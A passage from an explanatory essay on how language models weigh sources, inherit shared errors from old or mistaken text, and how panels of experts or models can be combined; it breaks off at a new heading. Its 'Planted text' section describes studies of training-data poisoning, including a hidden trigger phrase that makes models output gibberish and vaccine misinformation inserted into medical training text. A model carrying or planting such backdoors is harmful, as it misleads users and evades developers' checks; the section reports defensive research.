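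A learned cue can also change how much a model absorbs from new text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which famous people were given random aliases. The model was trained on definitions of these aliases, such as a statement that "xyz" was Cleopatra, each beginning with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with other training examples, such as a question whose answer was that xyz was a queen, while those with the second tag always conflicted with them. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without questions showing which were right. It answered questions about these aliases better when the definition carried the first tag.

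The effect was small, becoming noticeable at 1 billion weights and stronger in larger models. When asked directly who an alias was, the model did better on aliases whose definitions had a brand-new tag than on those whose definitions had the reliable one. This result remains unexplained and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to treat the reliable tag as a sign that a definition was true, although the discrepancy disappeared when both stages of training ran together.

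In real documents, which have no such tags, style may serve the same purpose. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. The versions were equally common but written in different styles. The model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the social media version 61% of the time, and a higher probability than the novel-style version 64% of the time. It also gave correctly spelled text a higher probability than text with errors 60% of the time.

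Li and colleagues then changed how often the supporting texts agreed with each style. When nine out of ten agreed with the novels, the model favored novels over newspapers, even for people those texts did not mention. When novels and newspapers had equal support, the preference disappeared. The same method made models prefer some invented newspapers over others. The models had learned to favor whichever source agreed with most of the other text.

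Weighing sources therefore works better than counting claims, though it still depends on what most texts say. It can favor a true claim that few texts contain if the claim's source agrees with the majority on other matters. But if most texts in a field share an error, the sources that repeat it will look more reliable than one that corrects it.

### Telling a model where a claim came from

Developers could label training documents with information about their sources. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes that standard training treats all documents as equivalent, and proposes putting each document's web address before its text. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), this let a model match ordinary training with 40% less text. Scrambled addresses also worked, so the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source rather than from a site's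 reputation. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a similar gain from detailed quality scores. These experiments measured general ability, so it is still unclear whether such labels would help a model learn a rare correction over a common error.

Labels in a prompt can help. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about passages that the EU had corrected. More than half of the 295 answers gave neither version, and 45% of the rest gave the wrong one. When shown both passages, the models picked the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. That rose to 93% when each passage carried its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction. The label almost gives the answer away, but without it the models could not tell which version was in force, which a database would record in its own field.

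Models are less dependable when they have to judge how far to trust a source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt named the answer chosen by a predictor that was right 0% of the time, which should rule that answer out, but both models tested became more likely to choose it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models when the prompt included a wrong hint. As the hint's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, a measure of how often Google's Gemma followed it rose from 1% to 59%, while the same measure for Alibaba's Qwen stayed between 26% and 28%.

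## Errors that the written record shares

Weighing sources against one another does not help when the trustworthy ones are wrong too. They may repeat a popular misconception or follow the mistaken science of their time, and sometimes someone plants false text where developers will collect it for training. Such falsehoods are usually coherent errors.

### Common misconceptions

Studies have not found that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but many people believe it does. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans collected 817 questions that invite such mistakes, about health, law, finance, politics and other subjects. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a refusal to comment passed, and they recorded separately whether the answer was informative.

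The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the model with 6 billion weights was 17% less truthful than the one with 125 million. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models imitate their training text better, including its falsehoods. Small models also give vaguer answers, which are less likely to contain false claims. But the larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions in the same format, so the format doesn't explain their lower truthfulness. Lin and colleagues had removed many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, which put it at a disadvantage, but truthfulness also fell with size in model families that weren't used to select the questions.

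The trend did not last. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares two DeepMind models on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Gopher, with 280 billion weights, scored 29.5%. Chinchilla, with only 70 billion weights but about four times as much training text, scored 43.6%, or 66.7% after seeing ten examples. Better prediction of ordinary text had therefore made a model more truthful, which is not what we would expect from the popularity argument. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), most of that model's improvement came from post-training, since the base model was only slightly better than its predecessor.

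High scores on TruthfulQA are now weak evidence that a model is truthful. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models have probably trained on them. In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja showed that the right answer could be picked 79.6% of the time using only a few simple rules about the answer options, without the question.

A newer test, from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), separates what is true from what sounds true. The model first saw obvious claims with correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). It then had to label 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. Each surprising truth followed 8 labeled examples, and each misconception followed 100. The model's answer was whichever of "True" and "False"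 it gave the higher probability.

Wen and colleagues ran the test on copies of OLMo 3 and Apertus that the developers had saved during pretraining. Both are open model families, and the versions tested had between 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Accuracy rose and fell repeatedly as the models switched between labeling claims by their truth and labeling them by how they sounded.

Wen and colleagues give these results only as graphs, but they report numbers for a similar arithmetic test. The answers to the example sums happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the final sum broke the pattern. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 got 81% of the final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

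Ordinary noise does not explain such swings, because scores on ten standard datasets stayed stable over the same period and one further training step barely changed the results. Averaging the weights of five copies reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues think that two ways of answering compete for limited capacity and that the most recent training text may determine which one the model uses. Larger models did label or calculate correctly more often, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

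The model is unlikely to have lost and relearned the length of Mercury's day within a few billion tokens. It more likely kept the fact but used it only sometimes, so this looks like another failure of recall. The test is also slightly unfair because the labeled examples fit both rules, so a model that labels claims by how they sound still follows the examples correctly, though not as the researchers wanted. All the tested copies were base models, and post-training could change which rule a finished chatbot follows.

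Some errors enter the record through published scientific studies. A journal may retract a study years after hundreds of papers have cited it, and few of those papers are ever corrected. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answering confidently without accounting for a later correction.

### Models trained only on old text

When everyone writing in a period was wrong about something, the text from that period contains no correction. Researchers can study this case by training a model only on text from before a chosen date.

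The largest such model so far is talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. Its developers chose that cutoff because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States. All the text comes from scanned paper, and scanning errors make training less efficient. In controlled experiments, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%.

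Teaching talkie to hold a conversation was also difficult, since ordinary chat data would have brought in modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues made questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. But they then used Claude to grade talkie's answers, which they acknowledge gave it some modern habits.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. For its conversational training, they accepted an answer only if every word came from the old source passage or from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

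Later text got into both models' training data anyway. An old book may have a modern introduction, and library records may give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch anachronisms, but an early version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-weight version can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

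Luo and colleagues traced some of their leaks to library catalogs, which may list every volume of a periodical under the year the series began. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, likely drawing on a congressional journal that began in 1789.

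The leaks appear to be small. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events and counted how often each model added any correct detail that was not in the question. No model did so for more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. However, talkie did so for only 53.3% of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM for only 20.3%, so both may have encoded more facts from after their cutoffs than they could recall.

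The published evidence on questions whose accepted answers science has since reversed consists of a few conversations with talkie. One user posted an exchange in which its answers supported the luminiferous ether, the invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, and expressed distrust of special relativity. *Will man ever fly around a moon?* (brontosaurusrex, 2026) gives talkie's reply to the title question, which included the statement "No one anticipates the possibility of flying around the moon" and described the matter as "purely speculative".

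Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic. Talkie's answer was that the propositions of logic "do not admit of any illustrations drawn from electricity". Claude Shannon showed in the late 1930s that circuits can represent Boole's logic, and digital computers depend on his result. Sloan admits that the test was unfair, because talkie had not been trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

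Luo and colleagues published TypewriterLM's answers about events and word meanings, but none about overturned science. We therefore have single replies from one model, and a differently worded question might have produced a different answer.

Even so, some of these replies were out of date by 1930. Most physicists had accepted relativity by then, and Jules Verne had anticipated a flight around the moon in a novel some sixty years earlier. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…* reports talkie's forecast that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days, but the liner *Bremen* had crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929.

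A model trained on text from a long period tends to give the view that filled the most pages, which may not be what experts thought at the end of that period. The likely reason is that old text outnumbers recent text. Most of TypewriterLM's training text comes from 1800 to 1900, so the model is less up to date than its 1913 cutoff suggests. The same imbalance could also explain why talkie predicted that there would be no second world war, even though its training text included details of that war.

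Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, make a more systematic comparison using 866 questions that ask for the answer a writer between 1831 and 1930 would have given. Nearly all the answers scored as correct come from texts of the time. They compared talkie's base model with a twin that Levine and colleagues had built with the same design but trained on the modern web. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie gave the highest probability to the period's answer 44.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the twin. Changing the training text was thus enough to shift which answers the model rated most probable. The score measures agreement with the period's answers, whether or not they were true. Talkie's conversational version scored only 25.1%, so its chats may be a poor guide to what its weights contain.

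### Would a model have ruled out flight?

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything people had written by then. They argue that it could never have sided with the people who turned out to be right.

1. Nearly all of those texts put the Earth at the center of the universe, and Ptolemy's calculations on that basis predicted the movements of the planets well.
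2. A language model has no measure of truth except how often claims and words appear in its training text.
3. The model would therefore have dismissed Galileo's view as a delusion. It would have been readier to accept the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer whose predictions were popular with educated readers.
4. Nothing in the text could have shown that one unpopular claim was right and another wrong. Finding out took new observations and experiments.

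Their other main example is powered flight, where both the texts and the available evidence supported the wrong conclusion. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a human could never fly. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd in 1903, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. A model from that time would have given a worse answer if it had given more weight to reliable sources, because eminent scientists were among the firmest doubters.

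Step 2 is too strong, but the conclusion still holds. Krestnikov's larger models favored correct solutions over equally common random errors, and Li and colleagues' model favored some styles of source over others. Neither tendency would have led a model to Galileo's view, because the Earth-centered universe was a coherent error that appeared in the most respected books of his time.

The flight example is less clear. Writers before 1903 disagreed, and Felin and Holweg note that people often pointed to birds as a reason for hope. A model that reflected this disagreement might have called flight unlikely rather than impossible, which would have been reasonable on the evidence available. Felin and Holweg concede that they chose a case in which the seeming delusion turned out to be true. A reference work that backed every idea the experts rejected would be wrong far more often than one that followed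 the experts.

People who judged flight from the published evidence mostly reached the conclusion that Felin and Holweg expect of a model, so the example does not show a difference between people and machines. Unlike LeConte, the Wrights tested their ideas by building gliders and a wind tunnel and measuring how much lift a wing gives. Sloan makes a similar point about Shannon, who worked with real circuits as well as books.

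Felin and Holweg also claim that a language model cannot produce new knowledge or reason. In a later study by Khaitan and colleagues, however, a model resolved nine open conjectures in geometry, whose answers could not have been in any training text. But mathematics is a special case, because a proof can be worked out entirely on paper. The Wrights, by contrast, needed measurements that no amount of reading could have supplied in 1900.

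A model trained only on text from before the first powered airplane flight in 1903 could show what that text would lead a model to say about flight. Talkie and TypewriterLM were both trained on text written after 1903. GPT-1900's training text stops before 1900, but the model added a correct detail for only 13.5% of the past events in Luo and colleagues' test, so its answers about flying machines would be weak evidence.

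### Planted text

Misconceptions and outdated science are common in the written record because many people sincerely repeat them. Someone who wants to mislead a model may need far less text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included a few planted documents. From these documents, the models learned to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt.

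About 250 malicious documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, which would make larger models harder to attack. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for still larger models or more complicated behavior.

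The experiment made the models misbehave when they saw the phrase, which is different from giving them a false belief. Without the phrase, they wrote normally, and nothing they had stored about the world needed to change. No other document used the phrase in a different way, whereas a model trained on a false claim about vaccines would also be trained on accurate pages about them. We therefore can't infer from the figure of 250 how many web pages it would take to make a model repeat a falsehood.

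Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced one million of a model's 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with misinformation about vaccines, which took about 2,000 articles. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. Souly and colleagues' trigger worked reliably with an eighth as many documents, while the vaccine articles changed only a small part of the model's output. This fits the idea that competing text offers some protection, though the two studies used different models and measures.

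That protection should be weakest for subjects that nobody else has written about. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes "bixonimania", an invented condition said to make eyes sore and itchy after too much screen time. Several popular chatbots presented it as real. No medical textbook says that bixonimania does not exist, so there was no accurate account to offset the false one. But chatbots can also search the web, and may have found the invented disease there, as they sometimes find propaganda sites, without having stored anything about it in their weights.

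Planted falsehoods are hard to detect from test scores. The models that Alber and colleagues corrupted did as well on standard medical benchmarks as clean ones. Comparing the models' answers with a knowledge graph, a structured database of accepted relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts, caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This check is only as reliable as its database, and would flag a correct new discovery until a curator added it.

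## Weighing experts who disagree when no answer key exists

Comparing a model's answers with a database catches errors only where the facts are already established. On many questions, experts still disagree, and there is no answer key to grade the experts against.

Some questions have no answer key now but will have one later. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives the example of whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. Only astronomers can work that out today, but on that day anyone in the town can check by looking up. Other questions could be answered if someone paid for the work. A laboratory could test whether a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells, but no laboratory can afford to test every drug on every gene. Some questions may never be settled. Plato and Xenophon wrote different versions of the speech that Socrates gave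 at his trial, and no transcript survives to show which is closer to what he said.

In all of these cases, someone who needs an answer now has to decide which experts to believe. The results of an eclipse or a drug test later show who was right, but a dispute about Socrates' speech may never be settled.

### What a layperson can go on

Goldman considers a layperson who has to choose between two experts and cannot judge the subject directly. He lists five kinds of evidence:

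1. **The experts' arguments.** A layperson usually can't check the premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing.
2. **Agreement from other experts.**
3. **Appraisals of the experts' competence**, including degrees and professional licenses.
4. **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies that drug companies sponsored, 5% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors.
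5. **Track records.**

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these kinds of evidence. A layperson can't check an astronomer's calculations but can see whether eclipses happened when predicted. Goldman warns against relying on a smooth delivery, since debaters and witnesses can practice it. Smoothness is an even poorer guide to a language model's reliability, because the model writes just as fluently when it is guessing.

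### When another expert adds nothing

Counting the experts on each side seems the simplest approach, but Goldman shows that it can go badly wrong. Suppose that an expert X believes a claim H. X's belief multiplies the odds in favor of H by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the odds change again by a factor of

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

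Suppose both experts are right 80% of the time and the odds start out even. X's belief raises the odds to 4 to 1. If Y reached the same view independently, they rise to 16 to 1. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many such disciples there are. The odds also stay at 4 to 1 if Y repeats X's opinions only half the time, provided Y is as likely to repeat the false ones as the true ones.

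Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Coady gives a qualified defense of siding with the larger number of experts. Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains it with a logic exam in which Chad copies his answer from Beth. If Chad checked her reasoning first, his agreement clearly adds support for the answer. It can add support even if he only checked that Beth is good at logic.

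For example, suppose Beth is equally likely to be a strong student, who is right 90% of the time, or a weak one, who is right 50% of the time. Given only her answer, the odds that it is right are 7 to 3. If Chad knows which kind of student she is, copies only from strong students, and has copied her answer, the odds rise to 9 to 1, even though he never looked at the question. Goldman's formula gives the same result, because Chad is more likely to have copied the answer if it is right. The objection therefore does not refute the formula, but a follower's opinion is not worthless merely because it came from someone else.

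Barnett still thinks that the number of people on each side can mislead, even when everyone is competent. In one example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people tell it from the chickens' strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the two answers are about equally likely, because the millions have in effect used one method once. Barnett proposes that agreement adds nothing when we could have predicted it with certainty.

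### What a majority vote assumes

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem that explains why independence matters. Several judges vote on a yes-or-no question, each with the same probability p of being right, and one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows.

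With eleven judges, a majority needs at least six votes. The chance that it is right is

P = Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. If each judge is right 60% of the time, this comes to about 75%. The table shows what happens when the assumptions fail.

| Panel | Majority right, 11 judges | Majority right, 101 judges |
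|---|---|---|
| Independent judges, each right 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| Judges who all copy one source that is right 60% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| Independent judges, each right 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

A judge who is usually right can do worse than chance on questions that attract a common misconception, perhaps answering only 40% of them correctly. On those questions, adding more such judges to the vote makes the wrong answer almost certain to win.

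### Estimating error rates from agreement

A simple vote gives every judge the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone. Suppose judges A, B and C each label the same 100 claims as true or false.

| Who disagrees with the other two | Number of claims | Chance that the majority is right, after one round |
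|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 47 | 99% |
| A | 11 | 64% |
| B | 21 | 89% |
| C | 21 | 89% |

One round works as follows:

1. **Take the majority's answers as provisionally correct.**
2. **Count how often each judge matches them.** A differs on 11 claims, so A's estimated accuracy is 89%. B and C each differ on 21, which gives 79%.
3. **Use these accuracies to reconsider each claim.** When A stands alone, one possibility is that B and C are right and A is wrong, which has a weight of 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.11 = 0.069. The other is that A is right and both of the others are wrong, with a weight of 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. The chance that the majority is right is 0.069 / (0.069 + 0.039), or 64%.
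4. **Recalculate the accuracies from the new chances.** A can now expect to be right on about 47 × 0.99 + 42 × 0.89 + 11 × 0.36 = 88 claims. B and C fall to about 75 each.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat until the numbers stop changing. In the third round, the majority's chance of being right against A drops just below one half. The estimates settle at 95% for A and 70% each for B and C, so A is 78% likely to be right when it disagrees with both. Unlike this simplified version, the full method gives each judge separate error rates for true and false claims and estimates how common true claims are.

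The method assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. It also assumes that they are mostly better than chance, because the same table would fit equally well if every answer were reversed. The method can fail if one judge copies another. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, C is right 60% of the time, and B copies C. B and C win every vote, so the first round puts their accuracy at 100%. A agrees with them on 58% of claims (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), so the best judge gets the lowest estimate. Later rounds change nothing, because an estimate of 100% leaves no chance that B and C are wrong.

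### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's "classical model" measures experts' accuracy directly, using test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. Risk analysts have applied it to experts' estimates of uncertain quantities in nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

1. **The experts give ranges.** For each quantity, an expert states a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it lies below the high one.
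2. **The analyst scores their calibration.** Over many test questions, 5% of the true values should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would miss these targets at least as badly by chance.
3. **The analyst scores how informative the ranges are.** Narrow ranges score higher than wide ones.
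4. **The analyst multiplies the two scores.** The product is the expert's weight, although an expert whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight at all. The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. The true values fall into the cautious expert's four intervals 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, which gives a calibration score of about 0.68. The overconfident expert, who gives narrow ranges, has counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 and a score of about 0.002. Even if the overconfident expert's ranges are two and a half times as informative, the cautious expert gets more than 99% of the weight.

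Cooke's model assumes that performance on the test questions carries over to the real one. That is plausible when the test questions concern past eruptions and the real one concerns next year's. But a historian's record on well-documented dates may be a poor guide to who is right about Socrates' speech. Experts can also all score well and then be wrong together if they learned the same mistaken theory and none of the test questions depends on it. Other approaches, such as peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and debate, are meant to elicit better answers when no test questions are available.

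### Whether several models make an independent panel

A panel of language models from different companies could share the same coherent errors, because the models learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. In one collection of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

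Even models with nothing in common would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for each model's own tendencies and still finds confident errors that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shares with Anthropic's Claude models. But its sample was small, and one comparison, with only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

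When models share the same errors, a majority vote can be unreliable, whatever the reason they agree. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

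Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

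k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless they made different mistakes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, while its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

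Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most people was not always mistaken. But the nine models were again worth only about two votes on a different task with a fixed answer key, so ambiguity doesn't explain the result. Kohli estimates that ten people would have been worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks.

With Dawid and Skene's method, the panel was right on 70.7% of the items, slightly fewer than with a simple vote. The method's best result came on another set, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, still well below the 96.3% that Kohli predicted for independent judges. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, note that such methods usually assume independent errors and fail when models share errors.

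Choosing models from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but Gorbett and colleagues found that it helped little. They tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false claims. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average for models of the same family, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.26, the average for models of different families, the rate is 8.2%. Even if their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. In tests that read the models' verdicts from their internal states, mixing families lowered the rate from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Using more accurate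 models would reduce shared errors even if their errors remained correlated.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone proved that at least 11% were. The check can't detect errors that both models make consistently, for example because they learned the same false rule.

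Even a perfect method for choosing among models' answers fails when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no method that selects one of their answers could score above 94.8%.

Averaging works better when errors scatter in different directions. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, repeatedly asked models questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median of 30 answers missed the true value by 49% on average, while the most frequent answer missed it by 107%. Very high and very low guesses have little effect on a median. But taking the median can't remove an error that all the answers share, and the models' forecasts of the 2024 US presidential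 election still leaned toward the Democrats.

### Forecasts and scientific evidence

Questions about the future give a fairer test of a panel, because nobody knows the answers when the models are trained. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. But all had been resolved by the time of the study, so some outcomes could have appeared in the models' training text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 70% of the questions resolved before its training cutoff and 44% of those resolved later.

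The leaks had exaggerated the differences between models. Douven averaged the forecasts of ten large commercial models and, separately, those of five small ones. The small models' Brier score was 35.8% worse than the large models' on the original 208 questions, but only 8.9% worse on 94 questions resolved after every model's cutoff. Of those 94, 46 were added for this purpose, but they do not explain the change, since the gap was 13.4% on the 48 that came from the original set.

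The average of all 15 models did poorly on the 94 late questions, with a Brier score of 0.313, where lower is better. Giving every event a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Douven then used 160 earlier questions to learn how much weight each model should get, much as Cooke's model uses test questions. The best set of weights scored 0.241, better than any single model but only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Larger weights tended to go to models whose errors differed from the others', largely regardless of their accuracy, which supports Goldman's emphasis on independence.

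People betting on Manifold did much better than the models. On the original questions, the models' average forecast had about twice the Brier score (lower is better) of the market price on the date of the latest training cutoff. But a betting market, like Douven's weights, depends on questions that somebody eventually resolves.

Scientists' disputes are often about how much a piece of evidence should count. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested how well language models judge this, using biological hypotheses such as that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells. They gave a model up to 16 results from related experiments and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. The real outcome was already known but not shown to the model.

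Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time, but their Brier scores were no better than those of a forecaster who always said 50%. Their probabilities were generally too low, and after each new result the models changed them more than the evidence justified.

Igoe and colleagues greatly improved a smaller open model's predictions by training it on known outcomes with scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. Its Brier score fell to 0.177. When they trained it on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, it kept between 26% and 70% of that performance, depending on the field. Its probabilities were still about the right size, but it had lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true. A model trained this way on questions researchers can settle may therefore do poorly on questions they can't settle.

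## Rewarding honest answers without an answer key

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but most people think it is Philadelphia. Those who know the right answer often also know that most others will get it wrong. An ordinary vote doesn't use this second piece of knowledge, but the method that Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* does. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted.

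### The surprisingly popular answer

Suppose 65% of people say yes, Philadelphia is the capital, but on average people predicted that 75% would. "No" then gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule picks "no", which is correct.

In Prelec and colleagues' poll, people who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, and people who said no expected to be outnumbered, so both groups predicted many yes votes. When the question was whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" got more votes than people predicted, so the rule kept the majority's correct answer.

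To explain why the rule works, Prelec and colleagues imagine that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know both figures but not which one applies, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90%. In a large poll, the actual yes vote will be close to 60%, below the predictions, if Philadelphia is not the capital, and close to 90%, above them, if it is.

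Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues proved this with two imaginary polls of perfectly rational voters that have the same votes and confidence levels but different right answers.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
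| Yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

They tested the rule on 490 items, covering state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where they also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. For most of the general knowledge questions, the predicted votes were close to an even split, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority.

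The art prices show that a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. When an artwork was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority vote placed it there only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

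### The Bayesian truth serum

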